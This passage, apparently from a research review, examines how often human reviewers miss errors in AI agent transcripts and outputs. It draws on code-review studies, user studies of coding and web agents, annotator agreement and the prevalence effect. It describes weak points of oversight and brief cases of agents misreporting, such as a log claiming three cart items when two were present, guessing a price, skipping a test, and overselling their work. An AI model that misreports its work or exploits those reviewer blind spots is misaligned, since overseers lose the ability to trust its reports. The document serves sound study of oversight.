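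### Does it matter where the problem is?

In the random search model, a defect near the end of an item is as easy to find as one near the start. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues tested this on code in *First Come First Served* (2022). They asked 106 developers to review a change with five short files and put one defect in the first file and another in the last. Some developers saw those two files swapped.

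One defect was in a function that gave no discount to customers at level 2, although according to the comment just above it, levels 2 to 4 should have received one. The other was a missing "break" statement, which doubled the shipping cost for British customers.

| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 left out | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
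| Missing "break" | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The odds of finding the discount error were 64% lower in the last file than in the first. Developers also found the missing "break" less often in the last file, but that difference could easily be chance. They had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1, so they may have given the last file less attention. Around three quarters of them thought that position hadn't affected whether they found each defect.

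Thirty of the 106 developers found neither defect, although no file was longer than 63 lines. Neither experience nor time spent on the review clearly predicted who would find the defects. Finding one defect did not change the chance of finding the other.

The effect looks much smaller in everyday work. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined 330,343 code changes in 182 open-source projects, counting a file as defective if the next change to it was part of a bug fix. By this measure, 56.7% of files in first position and 61.5% of files in thirtieth position were defective, and the overall correlation with position was only 0.022. The measure is crude, because it labels more than half of all files defective. Files also appear in alphabetical order, so position partly reflects the type of file. Many reviewers don't follow that order (45% departed from it in one study the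 paper cites).

The total amount to read had a clearer effect on attention. With each additional file in a change, the odds that a given file got any comment fell by 8.7%, so ten more files lowered them by about 60%. A file with no comments may not have been read closely, although a comment doesn't necessarily mean that a reviewer found an error.

Reviewers seem likely to pay less attention towards the end of a long transcript. The final message is probably an exception because it contains the agent's account of what it did, so the late middle might be the most neglected part. None of these studies tested this.

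### Problems that no single line shows

There is less evidence on scattered problems, but it supports the same conclusion. Fregnan and colleagues cite an experiment in which working memory, the ability to hold information in mind during a task, was associated with finding defects spread over several places in the code, but only weakly with finding other defects. *Sarbanes-Oxley* cites a study in which people missed errors in long spreadsheet formulas much more often than in short ones. Wagner found only one study by defect type, in which readers missed 29% of calculation errors and 53% of errors in how parts of a program connect. They also missed 83% of cosmetic errors, so distance can't be the only thing that makes a defect hard to find.

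Omissions also seem hard to catch. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of clinical trials. Such deficiencies often consist of missing information. Both defects in the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues were omissions, and about half of the developers found each one. These were easy to catch in one respect, because the text that revealed the omission was only a few lines away.

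### What carries over from inspection

The arithmetic for detection rates, false alarm rates, d′ and the effect of low prevalence is the same whether people are reading or inspecting foil.

The typical miss rate of 20% to 30% applies only to short items with clear rules, and only roughly. For longer material, the experiments with planted errors suggest that a single reader misses between a third and 70% of the errors. A team that has not measured its own detection rate should probably plan on missing about half of the problems in long transcripts, and more if the problems are subtle.

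Other findings carry over to agent transcripts in direction but not in size. Reviewers catch fewer errors when they rush, some kinds of problem are much harder to find than others, and people are poor judges of how much they have missed. The evidence on experience is mixed for text, as it is for aircraft. Fregnan and colleagues found no clear effect, while *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* cites a study in which reviewers' expertise was the best predictor of how many defects they found.

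Neither the formula for how detection grows with time nor the stopping times derived from it have been tested on text. None of these studies tracked how many problems readers had found after each minute, or filmed them to separate failures of search from failures of decision, as the FAA did. The division might be quite different for transcripts, because a reader who reaches line 9 but has forgotten the instruction in line 1 would count as having searched successfully and decided badly, even though they only needed a reminder of the instruction.

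## What happens when people check an AI agent's work

In 2026, two research groups published studies that, unlike the inspection and reading experiments above, had people check an AI agent's work. The researchers knew where the errors were. The participants were users deciding whether to accept the work, not dedicated transcript reviewers. They caught between 39% and 65% of the errors, depending on the study and how it presented the agent's work.

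### Programmers and silent defects

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people who knew Python to build six small features with a coding agent. For each feature, the agent wrote one function and the participant decided when it was ready to hand over. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions. They also had to run some automatic checks, and were warned that these covered only basic functionality.

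Each participant got two tasks in which the agent's code was correct and two with a visible failure, where the checks failed and a comment explained why. The other two tasks each contained a silent defect, an error that passes the visible checks and gives no outward sign. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%).

| What the function should do | Silent defect | Fixed |
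|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes in a room | Also merged back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 (8%) |
| List who attended each class | Left people out of their second class | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| Give each machine's current status | Kept the first reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 (33%) |
| Put people in a queue for a class | Kept a person's first-listed request, not their earliest | 5 of 11 (45%) |
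| Merge duplicate tags, ignoring capitals | Separated them again when sorting | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| Add up charges and refunds | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 (75%) |

The range is so wide that a different set of six defects could easily have given an average of 20% or 60%. Dissanayake and colleagues didn't anticipate these differences when they piloted the tasks. Anyone who measures reviewers with seeded cases could have the same trouble, since whoever plants a problem may not be able to tell how hard it is to find.

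More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no difference.

Participants were usually confident when they were wrong. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix a silent defect (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was barely higher when they had fixed the defect. After the first three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had done, but their confidence was no more accurate in the next three.

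Time spent on the task was more informative. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. That fits the random-search model, in which longer searches find more, but it isn't clear how much the extra time helped, because participants who found a defect also had to spend time fixing it.

Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked also worked better than asking how confident they were. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.9 points higher (out of 5) on the task where they caught the defect. The ratings were only useful for comparing tasks done by the same person, because a participant who always gave high ratings wasn't necessarily more thorough than one who gave low ratings.

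### Where the checking broke down

In the billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal this, because the total should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't. Dissanayake and colleagues checked the logs of all 71 tasks to see whether each participant had done something that could expose the defect, and what happened next.

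| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Did only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested for a specific problem, but not the one present | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Transcript reviewers only have to report problems, so a fairer detection rate would also count the four defects that participants recognised but did not fix. That rate is 32 of 71, or 45%.

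The table also allows a rough split into search and decision. Participants came across evidence of the defect in 37 of the 71 tasks (52%) and recognised it in 32 of those 37 (86%). Search was the weaker stage, as it was for most of the aircraft inspectors. However, the logs don't record what people were thinking, so someone who read the faulty line and thought it was fine would count as never having found the evidence. The true share of search failures is therefore probably somewhat lower.

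Most participants who missed a defect had tried to check the agent's work. In 65 of the 71 tasks, they did at least some checking beyond what the study required, but it was often too general. Some asked the agent to check its own code or write the tests, which produced more test results but didn't necessarily show what remained untested. One participant who did better noticed that the supplied example never tried different capitalisation, tested that requirement separately and saw the code fail.

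Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three. They were no more likely to do extra checks in the later tasks, but their checks were better targeted and they understood the results better. Practice probably explains part of the improvement. Seeing the first results may also have helped, though transcript reviewers rarely get this kind of feedback. One participant began to suspect "a trap in the questions" after failing a task they had thought was fine.

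### After a visible failure

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

This would be a very large effect, but the 1 of 11 comes from only six people, and the 12 of 24 from twelve. Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive. The difference remained after they adjusted for task difficulty, but with so few people that is not very reassuring. There was also no overall benefit, as participants fixed about 40% of silent defects whether these came before or after the visible failure in the same set of three tasks. That comparison is a bit muddled, because by the second set everyone had already seen a visible failure in the first.

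If the effect is real, a reviewer who has just found an obvious breach might read the next transcript carefully but relax after a single clean one. Most transcripts are clean, so the extra care would usually be brief.

### Following a web agent's steps

The participants in that experiment mostly judged finished code. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) is closer to transcript review because its participants had a record of the agent's steps to read. The agent, Magentic-UI, works in a web browser and shows its plan, actions, reasoning and screenshots. The paper reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

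In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. They asked the agent to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart, list all the tuna appetisers on a recipe website, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The result was wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts at the pizza task, 5 of 10 at the recipe task and 10 of 12 at the aquarium task.

These figures are not miss rates, because participants could change the plan or try again, and some noticed an error but failed to correct it. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

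The pizza error shows how an agent's log can mislead a reviewer. A participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order, and according to the log, the cart contained three items. The participant believed this, but the cart in the browser contained only two. Another participant, working on the aquarium task, saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but decided to trust it anyway. In the terms used earlier, the first was a failure of search, because the participant never looked at the cart, and the second was a failure of decision.

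Participants also disagreed about what counted as an error. One noticed that the agent had found only five of six recipes and thought that was "probably good enough". Others changed their goals after seeing what the agent had done. Users are entitled to change their goals, but a transcript reviewer who did not set the task cannot know whether five recipes are enough.

### Three ways to show the same kind of run

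In the second study, participants judged whether the agent's answers to questions were correct after it had finished. Each answer came with one of three summaries, and participants could always open the full record. The summary was either a flowchart of the agent's main steps, a short written explanation with links to screenshots, or a specification (a checklist of what a correct answer required) with a list of the agent's assumptions.

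| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers judged correctly | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 7.1 minutes |
| Explanation with links | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 4.9 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 9.0 minutes |

The specification appears to work much better than the flowchart, but each display had its own three questions, so easier questions could explain some of the difference. Participants also spent the most time with the specification and opened the full record more often when using it. Extra time can't explain all the differences between displays, though, because participants caught more errors with the written explanation than with the flowchart, in less time.

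When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". For the aquarium question, a sensible person would look up the prices of annual passes and day tickets, multiply the day ticket price by four visits and subtract. A flowchart of the agent's run would show much the same steps and give no sign that the agent had guessed one of the prices.

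A reader who compares the agent's plan with their own can learn whether the plan was good, but not whether the agent carried it out properly. If most wrong answers come from a good plan with one badly executed step, good plans are almost as common behind wrong answers as behind right ones, so a good plan is only weak evidence that the answer is right. Comparing plans can still expose a missing step. One participant correctly rejected an answer because the agent had never read the reviews to see whether the reviewer had a child, as the question required.

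Screenshots could mislead participants in a similar way. Participants took screenshots that supported the agent's answer as confirmation, but these came only from pages the agent had visited, so participants wouldn't learn about a better source that the agent had ignored. Several participants also thought they had checked everything when they had missed a relevant detail or hadn't opened all the screenshots.

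### A faster display that caught no more errors

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification and the full record in one interface. Clicking on a requirement took the reader to the lines and screenshots that supported it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary record. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants had about five minutes per answer.

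| | Ordinary record | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when they caught a wrong answer | 4.5 minutes | 3.8 minutes |
| Average confidence when they missed one (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that the new interface made no meaningful difference to accuracy. Counts derived from their percentages and average ratings show that participants caught exactly as many wrong answers with either display, and that the small gain in accuracy came from rejecting two fewer right answers. With the ordinary record, participants' d′ was about 1.5, close to the 1.4 of the inspectors who checked foil tabs.

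The rise in confidence is worrying because reviewers who miss an error and feel confident are unlikely to look again. One possible cause is the green tick beside each completed requirement. The researchers wrote the checklists by hand but based them on the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the interface showed a tick and made the false claim more convincing. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere.

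These results are uncertain because the study had only 12 participants. The time saved when catching errors could be due to chance, and the confidence interval for the rise in participants' confidence barely excludes zero. Participants could also use the browser to do the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the displays.

A better display helped more in another experiment, in which people knew what they were looking for. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), 20 people who had used coding agents answered ten multiple-choice questions about extracts from real coding sessions, for instance about where an error was or what had caused it. They got 95% right with a visual display of the agent's steps and 76% with the ordinary log. Someone who is asked where an error is already knows that there is one, whereas a transcript reviewer usually has to work out whether there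 is anything to find.

Changing when people get involved may not solve the problem either. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to oversee agents that use a computer, in which the choice of method had a larger effect on how many problematic actions users were exposed to than on their ability to correct them.

### How developers check agents at work

People in experiments know that somebody is watching them, so they may check more carefully than usual. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews from July and August 2025 with 17 experienced developers about how they oversee coding agents in their jobs. Twelve of the developers worked at the same company as the researchers. The interviews show which kinds of checking people rely on, but they can't provide a miss rate.

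The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, preferring to agree on a plan beforehand and review the result afterwards. Dhanorkar and colleagues think this was partly because the developers gave agents small tasks, which finished quickly and were fairly easy to review. People who give an agent a whole day's work might watch it more, or they might have a much longer record to read at the end.

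Developers used four shortcuts when they reviewed the result:

- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done. One said he or she looked at the plan and didn't care what the agent did in between.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, since reading test results is much quicker than reading code.
- They glanced through the code, the agent's reasons and its summary of changes for anything odd.
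- They trusted the agent when it used a programming language or library they didn't know.

The experiments suggest that the first two shortcuts are risky. A silent defect passes the tests by definition, and an agent can execute a step badly even when its plan is sensible. People understandably trust the agent in unfamiliar areas, so they check least where they are least able to notice an error. Beginners in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues missed most of the silent defects, and their confidence was not correspondingly lower.

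The developers seemed to match their effort to the stakes. One read and approved every line, because colleagues would ask exactly how the code worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype whose design didn't matter. This is reasonable as long as developers judge the stakes correctly. The invented agent that skipped a test was only fixing a date format, so a developer could easily have decided that its work wasn't worth a close look.

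Reviewing also took more effort than some had expected. Developers found it slow to understand code they hadn't written, even when they only wanted to change a font size. Each time they asked the agent to fix something, they felt they had to review everything again, because the agent might have changed other parts.

### Would dedicated reviewers do better?

Dedicated reviewers have some advantages over these participants. They can train for the job and learn what typically goes wrong, and they aren't trying to finish a task of their own. One of the programmers said the tasks felt low-stakes and didn't seem to deserve much effort. But dedicated reviewers didn't write the instructions, may not know the subject and have many transcripts to read. The programmers could also run the code on any example they liked, which transcript reviewers often can't do.

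The samples are also too small to give a precise figure. A simple 95% confidence interval runs from 29% to 51% for the 28 of 71 silent defects, and from 35% to 72% for the 13 of 24 wrong answers. The real uncertainty is greater, because each participant contributed several judgements and there were only a few different errors.

Errors were far more common in these studies than in most real collections of transcripts. A third of the programmers' tasks had a silent defect and another third had a visible failure. At least half of the answers in the later two web-agent studies were wrong. Participants had good reason to expect errors, so they may have caught a larger share of them than would a reviewer who sees one problem in 500 transcripts.

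The biggest difference is probably the kind of error. Participants judged whether the code or the answer was right. They weren't looking for broken rules, such as the skipped test in the invented transcript, so these experiments don't measure how often people catch an agent that does the job properly but breaks a rule along the way.

### How often two people agree about a transcript

To measure how often reviewers catch unintended behaviour, researchers need to know which transcripts contain it, and they usually rely on other people's judgements for this. Researchers who label transcripts often report how much their annotators agree, which gives some idea of how reliable these labels are.

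The usual measure is Cohen's kappa (κ), which allows for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Correcting for chance matters most when one answer is much more common than the other. Two people who each report a problem in a random 1% of transcripts will agree on about 98% of them, but their kappa will be about 0.

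Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaDiana*, had two people label 42 transcripts, mostly of agents failing at reasoning problems. For each transcript, they decided whether each of 17 kinds of error was present, such as misreading a tool's output or repeating a step without making progress. That made 714 decisions. The two people agreed on 86.8% of them, which sounds good, but kappa was only 0.47. They said "no error" most of the time, so chance alone would have produced about 75% agreement:

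κ = (0.868 − 0.75) ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 0.47

It is possible to work back from the published figures to the approximate number of decisions of each type.

| Decision | Number |
|---|---|
| Both marked the error | about 57 |
| Only one marked it | about 94 |
| Neither marked it | about 563 |

Of the roughly 151 errors that at least one of the two annotators marked, both marked only 57. Some of this disagreement may be about categories, since an error that both annotators noticed but categorised differently counts as two disagreements. Even so, a detection rate could differ considerably depending on which annotator's marks it is measured against.

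People agree more when the question is simpler. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), annotators used written rules for each computer task to judge whether the agent had completed it, and kappa was between 0.77 and 0.88. In *LocalLSTC* (2026), two people looked for problems in 185 transcripts, and kappa was 0.75 for whether there was any problem. They disagreed on this for about one transcript in eight. Kappa for particular kinds of problem ranged from 0.47 to 0.79, and they chose exactly the same labels for only 63% of the transcripts. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) reports an initial kappa of only 0.3 to 0.4 for detailed types of failure, largely because of borderline cases and inconsistent readings of the categories.

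Safety problems show a similar pattern. For *ATBench* (2026), three graduate students who had worked on agent safety labelled 50 transcripts of unsafe behaviour. They matched the final labels 80% to 88% of the time on what harm the behaviour could cause, but only 60% to 72% of the time on how the agent had gone wrong. Because all 50 were unsafe, the exercise didn't measure whether the students would have noticed unsafe transcripts mixed in with safe ones.

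Reviewers also find it harder to agree on where a long run went wrong. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators looked for the step with the critical error. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa for more than two people, was 0.91 on one set of tasks and 0.67 on longer coding runs. The second figure overstates agreement because it leaves out the 24 coding runs, out of 110, in which no two annotators picked the same step.

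Reviewers can also agree because they missed the same things. *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports kappas of 0.78 to 0.94 for labels on failed coding runs, but a model had drafted the labels and both annotators checked the same draft. If the draft missed something, both of them may have missed it too, and that would count as agreement.

Labels that people have settled on can also be wrong. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes an expert's review of 30 runs from a collection that people had already labelled. The expert found eight false positives, which were failed runs counted as successes. In one, the agent had to find a product whose picture was a screenshot of a desktop computer, but it chose one with a screenshot of a phone.

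Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a model reread 88 failed runs in which people had marked the decisive mistake. In 37 of them, the model traced the error to an earlier step. People had marked the step where a correct action would have rescued the run, while the model looked for where the error began, so these differences aren't necessarily human mistakes. But a reviewer who reads only the part around the decisive mistake could miss its cause.

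Some wrong labels come from pressing the wrong key rather than from errors of reading or judgement. In *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026), an annotator decided whether a human supervisor should have stepped in during each of 60 very short episodes. In three of them, the annotator meant to answer yes but pressed the key for no. Correcting these slips raised the kappa between the annotator and an automatic rule from 0.79 to 0.92.

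Three slips in 60 is 5%, or fifty times the minimum error rate of one in a thousand given for very simple inspection tasks. The true rate could be much lower, since three slips are too few for a precise estimate. More reading time wouldn't have prevented them, because the annotator had already found the problem and judged it correctly.

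## Why rare problems are missed more often

Problems are much rarer in most real collections of transcripts than they were in the experiments on agents' work. People miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

### The baggage experiment

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner described the effect in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). They showed people pictures somewhat like X-rays of luggage and asked whether each contained a target. Fleck and Mitroff report in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007) that people in that study missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures had one, and 30% when 1% did.

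Fleck and Mitroff then ran a similar experiment with a level in between. Ten people looked for a tool among up to 18 blurred grey pictures of toys, fruit, clothes and birds. They could look for as long as they liked.

| Displays with a tool | Tools missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% |

As tools became rarer, the miss rate rose and the false alarm rate fell. For these average rates, d′ is about 3.7 in every row, so people seem to have been just as good at telling tools from other things when tools were rare, but they were much less willing to say they saw one.

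### Stricter judgement and earlier quitting

One explanation is that people adopt a stricter criterion when they expect few problems. In signal detection theory, this is the right thing to do. Suppose that correct answers cost nothing. The best policy is then to report a problem only when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a bad item as from a good one, where

β = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

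and p is the prevalence. If both errors cost the same, β is 1 at a prevalence of 50% and 499 at the 0.2% of the example with 10,000 transcripts. If a miss costs 499 times as much as a false alarm, β is back to 1. The habit of doubting rare events is therefore sensible in everyday life, but harmful when the rare event is the one that matters.

The other explanation is that people stop searching earlier. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on baggage X-rays, reports that people look at fewer objects as targets become rarer, and are quicker to answer that there is no target. Under the formula given earlier for the best stopping time, the best reading time also falls by T × ln 2 each time prevalence halves, which is 2.8 minutes when T is 4 minutes.

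Eye tracking can separate failures of search from failures of decision, as the FAA's video did for the crack panels. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 32 students looked for a T or an O among 24 letters, with each target in 10% of the displays. The students missed 32% of the targets. Slightly more than half of these misses were failures of search, in which the students never looked at the target. The rest were failures of decision, in which they looked straight at it. When they correctly answered that there was no target, they had looked at an average of only 16.5 of the 24 letters.

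Early quitting may not fully explain the misses. When Wolfe and colleagues slowed people down by giving them "speeding tickets" for fast answers, miss rates stayed fairly high. Fleck and Mitroff object that people may have just waited before starting to search, in which case the tickets didn't make them search any longer.

### Are the misses just hasty key presses?

Fleck and Mitroff thought that many people in these experiments saw the target but had already pressed the key for "no". They gave another ten people a key for reversing their previous answer. Before corrections, this group missed 8%, 19% and 27% of the tools at the three levels of prevalence, much like the first group. After corrections, they missed 4%, 10% and 10%, so rarity no longer had a clear effect. Almost all the corrections reversed misses, and false alarms stayed very rare.

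This is a serious objection to the laboratory results, where people gave 1,400 answers, each in under three seconds. However, *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* reports that later studies found only a marginal benefit from corrections when the task was difficult. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that hasty answers could explain misses in radiology, where a reader spends 30 to 90 seconds on an image, and concluded that the cause there was probably something other than rarity. But a later study of mammograms found that readers missed cancers much more often when they were rare than when they were common.

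Someone who reads a transcript for several minutes before writing a verdict probably makes few slips of this kind. Approving an agent's actions as it works is much more like the laboratory task, because the reviewer may press "yes" hundreds of times a day. A correction key wouldn't help the reviewer much if the agent had already done something irreversible, such as deleting files.

### Cancers in the clinic

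Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested 14 radiologists during their normal work. Over nine months, the researchers added 100 old mammograms, half of which showed a cancer, to a hospital's breast screening workload under fictitious names. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. None of the radiologists reported recognising an inserted case. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 in one session of about three hours, knowing that it was a study.

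| | In the clinic (about 1% cancers) | In the test session (50% cancers) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases reported | 20% | 27% |

The radiologists in the clinic missed 15 of the 50 cancers. In the test session, all six readers found seven of those 15, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so all 15 were visible to someone looking for them.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the test session, reporting a healthy case did not send a real woman for more tests, so the radiologists may have been more willing to report doubtful cases. Evans and colleagues reply that people should be more motivated when they think the patients are real. This addresses whether the radiologists tried harder in the test session, but not whether they were more willing to report doubtful cases there.

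A stricter criterion doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. The rates give a d′ of about 1.8 in the test session and 1.4 in the clinic. If only the criterion had changed, the miss rate would have risen from 12% to about 17%, but it rose to 30%. This calculation is rough because there were only 50 healthy cases. The radiologists may also have searched less thoroughly in the clinic.

A test set can overstate how well reviewers catch problems in transcripts. Reviewers who catch 88% of problems when half of the transcripts contain one could well catch only 70% in their normal work, where problems are rarer.

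### Airport screeners and very rare items

Becker and colleagues cite research that found the prevalence effect in US airport security officers too. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for screeners, but a high miss rate alone can't show how much rarity contributed to it.

Data from a luggage-screening game suggest that detection rates keep falling as targets become very rare. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches by players. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the gap may exist because players had few chances to learn what the rarest items looked like.

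Players' tendency to miss an item depended on how often that particular item appeared, not on how often they saw illegal items of any kind. A transcript reviewer might therefore stay alert to skipped tests, which turn up every week, and still overlook an agent that submits a form on a government website. The worst actions can be extremely rare. In Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations, six of 141,006 runs were affected, a prevalence of about 0.004%, which is far lower than any in these experiments.

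### Rare malicious emails

The evidence on text is thinner and contradictory. Sawyer and Hancock (2018) had people do simulated clerical work with 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%. But Kaspersky's *Phishing psychology* (2019) points out that there were only 33 participants, all students. Each person in the 1% group saw three attacks, so the whole group saw about 33 if the groups were equal in size. In *Cyber Vigilance*, Sawyer also found that people monitoring for cyberattacks did worse when signals were less likely.

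Wei (2023), in *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, tried to reproduce the email result using real emails, of which 1%, 3%, 5% or 20% were phishing. Miss rates, criterion and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups. This doesn't rule out an effect, because people in a 1% group see few phishing emails, which makes their miss rate hard to measure. Wei may also have found no difference because the participants only had to spot phishing, whereas Sawyer and Hancock's had clerical work to do. If so, dedicated transcript reviewers might suffer less from the effect than users who check an agent's work in passing.

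### When rarity makes people report more

Levari and colleagues (2018) found a seemingly opposite effect, in which people widen a category as its clear members become rare. They call this prevalence-induced concept change. In one experiment, people picked out blue dots from a series running from blue to purple. As blue dots became rare, people started to call purple dots blue. In another, people judged research proposals, and as unethical proposals became rare, they started to reject harmless ones.

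Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, argues that feedback determines which of these two effects occurs when targets are rare. In one experiment, 106 people looked for a T among Ls and learned after each answer whether they were right. When the share of displays with a T fell from 80% to 20%, they missed a larger share of the Ts and gave up sooner. In a second experiment, 98 people did the same task without feedback. Their miss rate did not reliably change, but they raised more false alarms when Ts were rare. Cox suggests that people without feedback may suspect they are missing targets and so become more willing to report one.

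Feedback can't be the only thing that matters, because Fleck and Mitroff gave none and still found a large rise in misses. They did, however, tell people before each set of displays how common targets would be. Radiologists also know from experience that cancer is rare. So the prevalence effect seems most likely when people know that problems are rare and a problem is easy to define. Widening seems most likely when the category is vague and nobody corrects the person's judgements. (Levari and colleagues found that warning people about the change didn't prevent it, so knowing about rarity may not protect a vague category.)

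Transcript reviewers look for both easily defined problems, such as a deleted folder, and matters of degree, such as an agent overselling its work. As agents improve, the same reviewers could miss a larger share of deleted folders and start reporting mild exaggerations that they would have let pass a year earlier. A team that tracks the share of transcripts its reviewers report could then see no change even though the agents were behaving better.

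### The effect on 10,000 transcripts

The example assumed that reviewers catch 75% of the 20 problems. Suppose that rarity lowers this to 60%. Nobody has measured the effect for transcripts, but this 15-point drop is slightly smaller than the drops of 18 points in the mammogram study and 21 points in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment. The 60% may be too low, because the 75% was based on industrial inspection, where defects are often rare already.

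Reviewers would now catch 12 problems and miss 8. The number of false alarms depends on why detection fell.

| | Problems caught | False alarms | Reports that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumption | 15 | 499 | 3% |
| Stricter criterion, same d′ | 12 | about 190 | 6% |
| Earlier quitting | 12 | about 400 | 3% |

The last row assumes that false alarms fall in proportion to how much of each transcript reviewers read. If T is 4 minutes, reviewers would stop after 3.7 minutes instead of 5.5, saving about 310 hours over the whole set.

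Both changes could look like progress to a manager. A stricter criterion leaves fewer reports to check, and a larger share of them are correct. When reviewers quit earlier, the team finishes sooner. The team won't know about the three extra misses unless it has another way to find them.

### Bursts of frequent problems

Telling people about the effect doesn't seem to help. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Visual Search Gets Real*, Wolfe describes people who hear the warning and agree with it but still miss the target.

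In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tested seven ways to improve the detection of rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one worked. It interrupted the ordinary work with bursts of displays in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. The bursts also increased false alarms.

Becker and colleagues got the benefit without that drawback. They added 50 displays with feedback to 250 ordinary ones, either in a burst or scattered among the rest, and both versions raised detection. In two later experiments with scattered displays, detection of the ordinary targets rose from 68% to 76% and from 69% to 74%. False alarms did not rise, but they were so rare in these simple letter tasks that the result may not hold for transcripts, where many harmless actions look suspicious.

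The added displays only helped people find targets like the ones they contained. When every added display had a T, people got better at finding Ts but not Os. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at letters resembling the frequently added target, which may explain the result. A team that adds many examples of skipped tests for reviewers to find should therefore expect them to get better at finding skipped tests, but probably not at noticing a kind of misbehaviour nobody has thought of.

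Added displays helped even people who got no feedback, which suggests that the displays work mainly by making targets seem more common. Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback, partly because a missed target can't make targets seem more common unless the person finds out they missed it.

Raising prevalence this way could require too many extra transcripts. In the first experiment by Becker and colleagues, the scattered displays all had a target, which raised prevalence from 10% to 25%. To reach 25% in the set of 10,000 transcripts, a team would have to add about 3,300 with known problems. Reading them would take about 200 hours at 3.7 minutes each. If detection then rose by six to eight percentage points, reviewers would find one or two more of the 20 real problems. Seeded cases used only to measure the detection rate are too few to have this effect. About 80 would raise prevalence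 to 1%, and radiologists still missed 30% of cancers at that level.

Airports already use a similar system, in which software projects fictitious threats into X-ray images of real bags and tells screeners when they have spotted one. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system compared with those that hadn't. However, those airports may have made other changes as well, and the performance data are classified. In medicine, however, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity compared with having two people screen.

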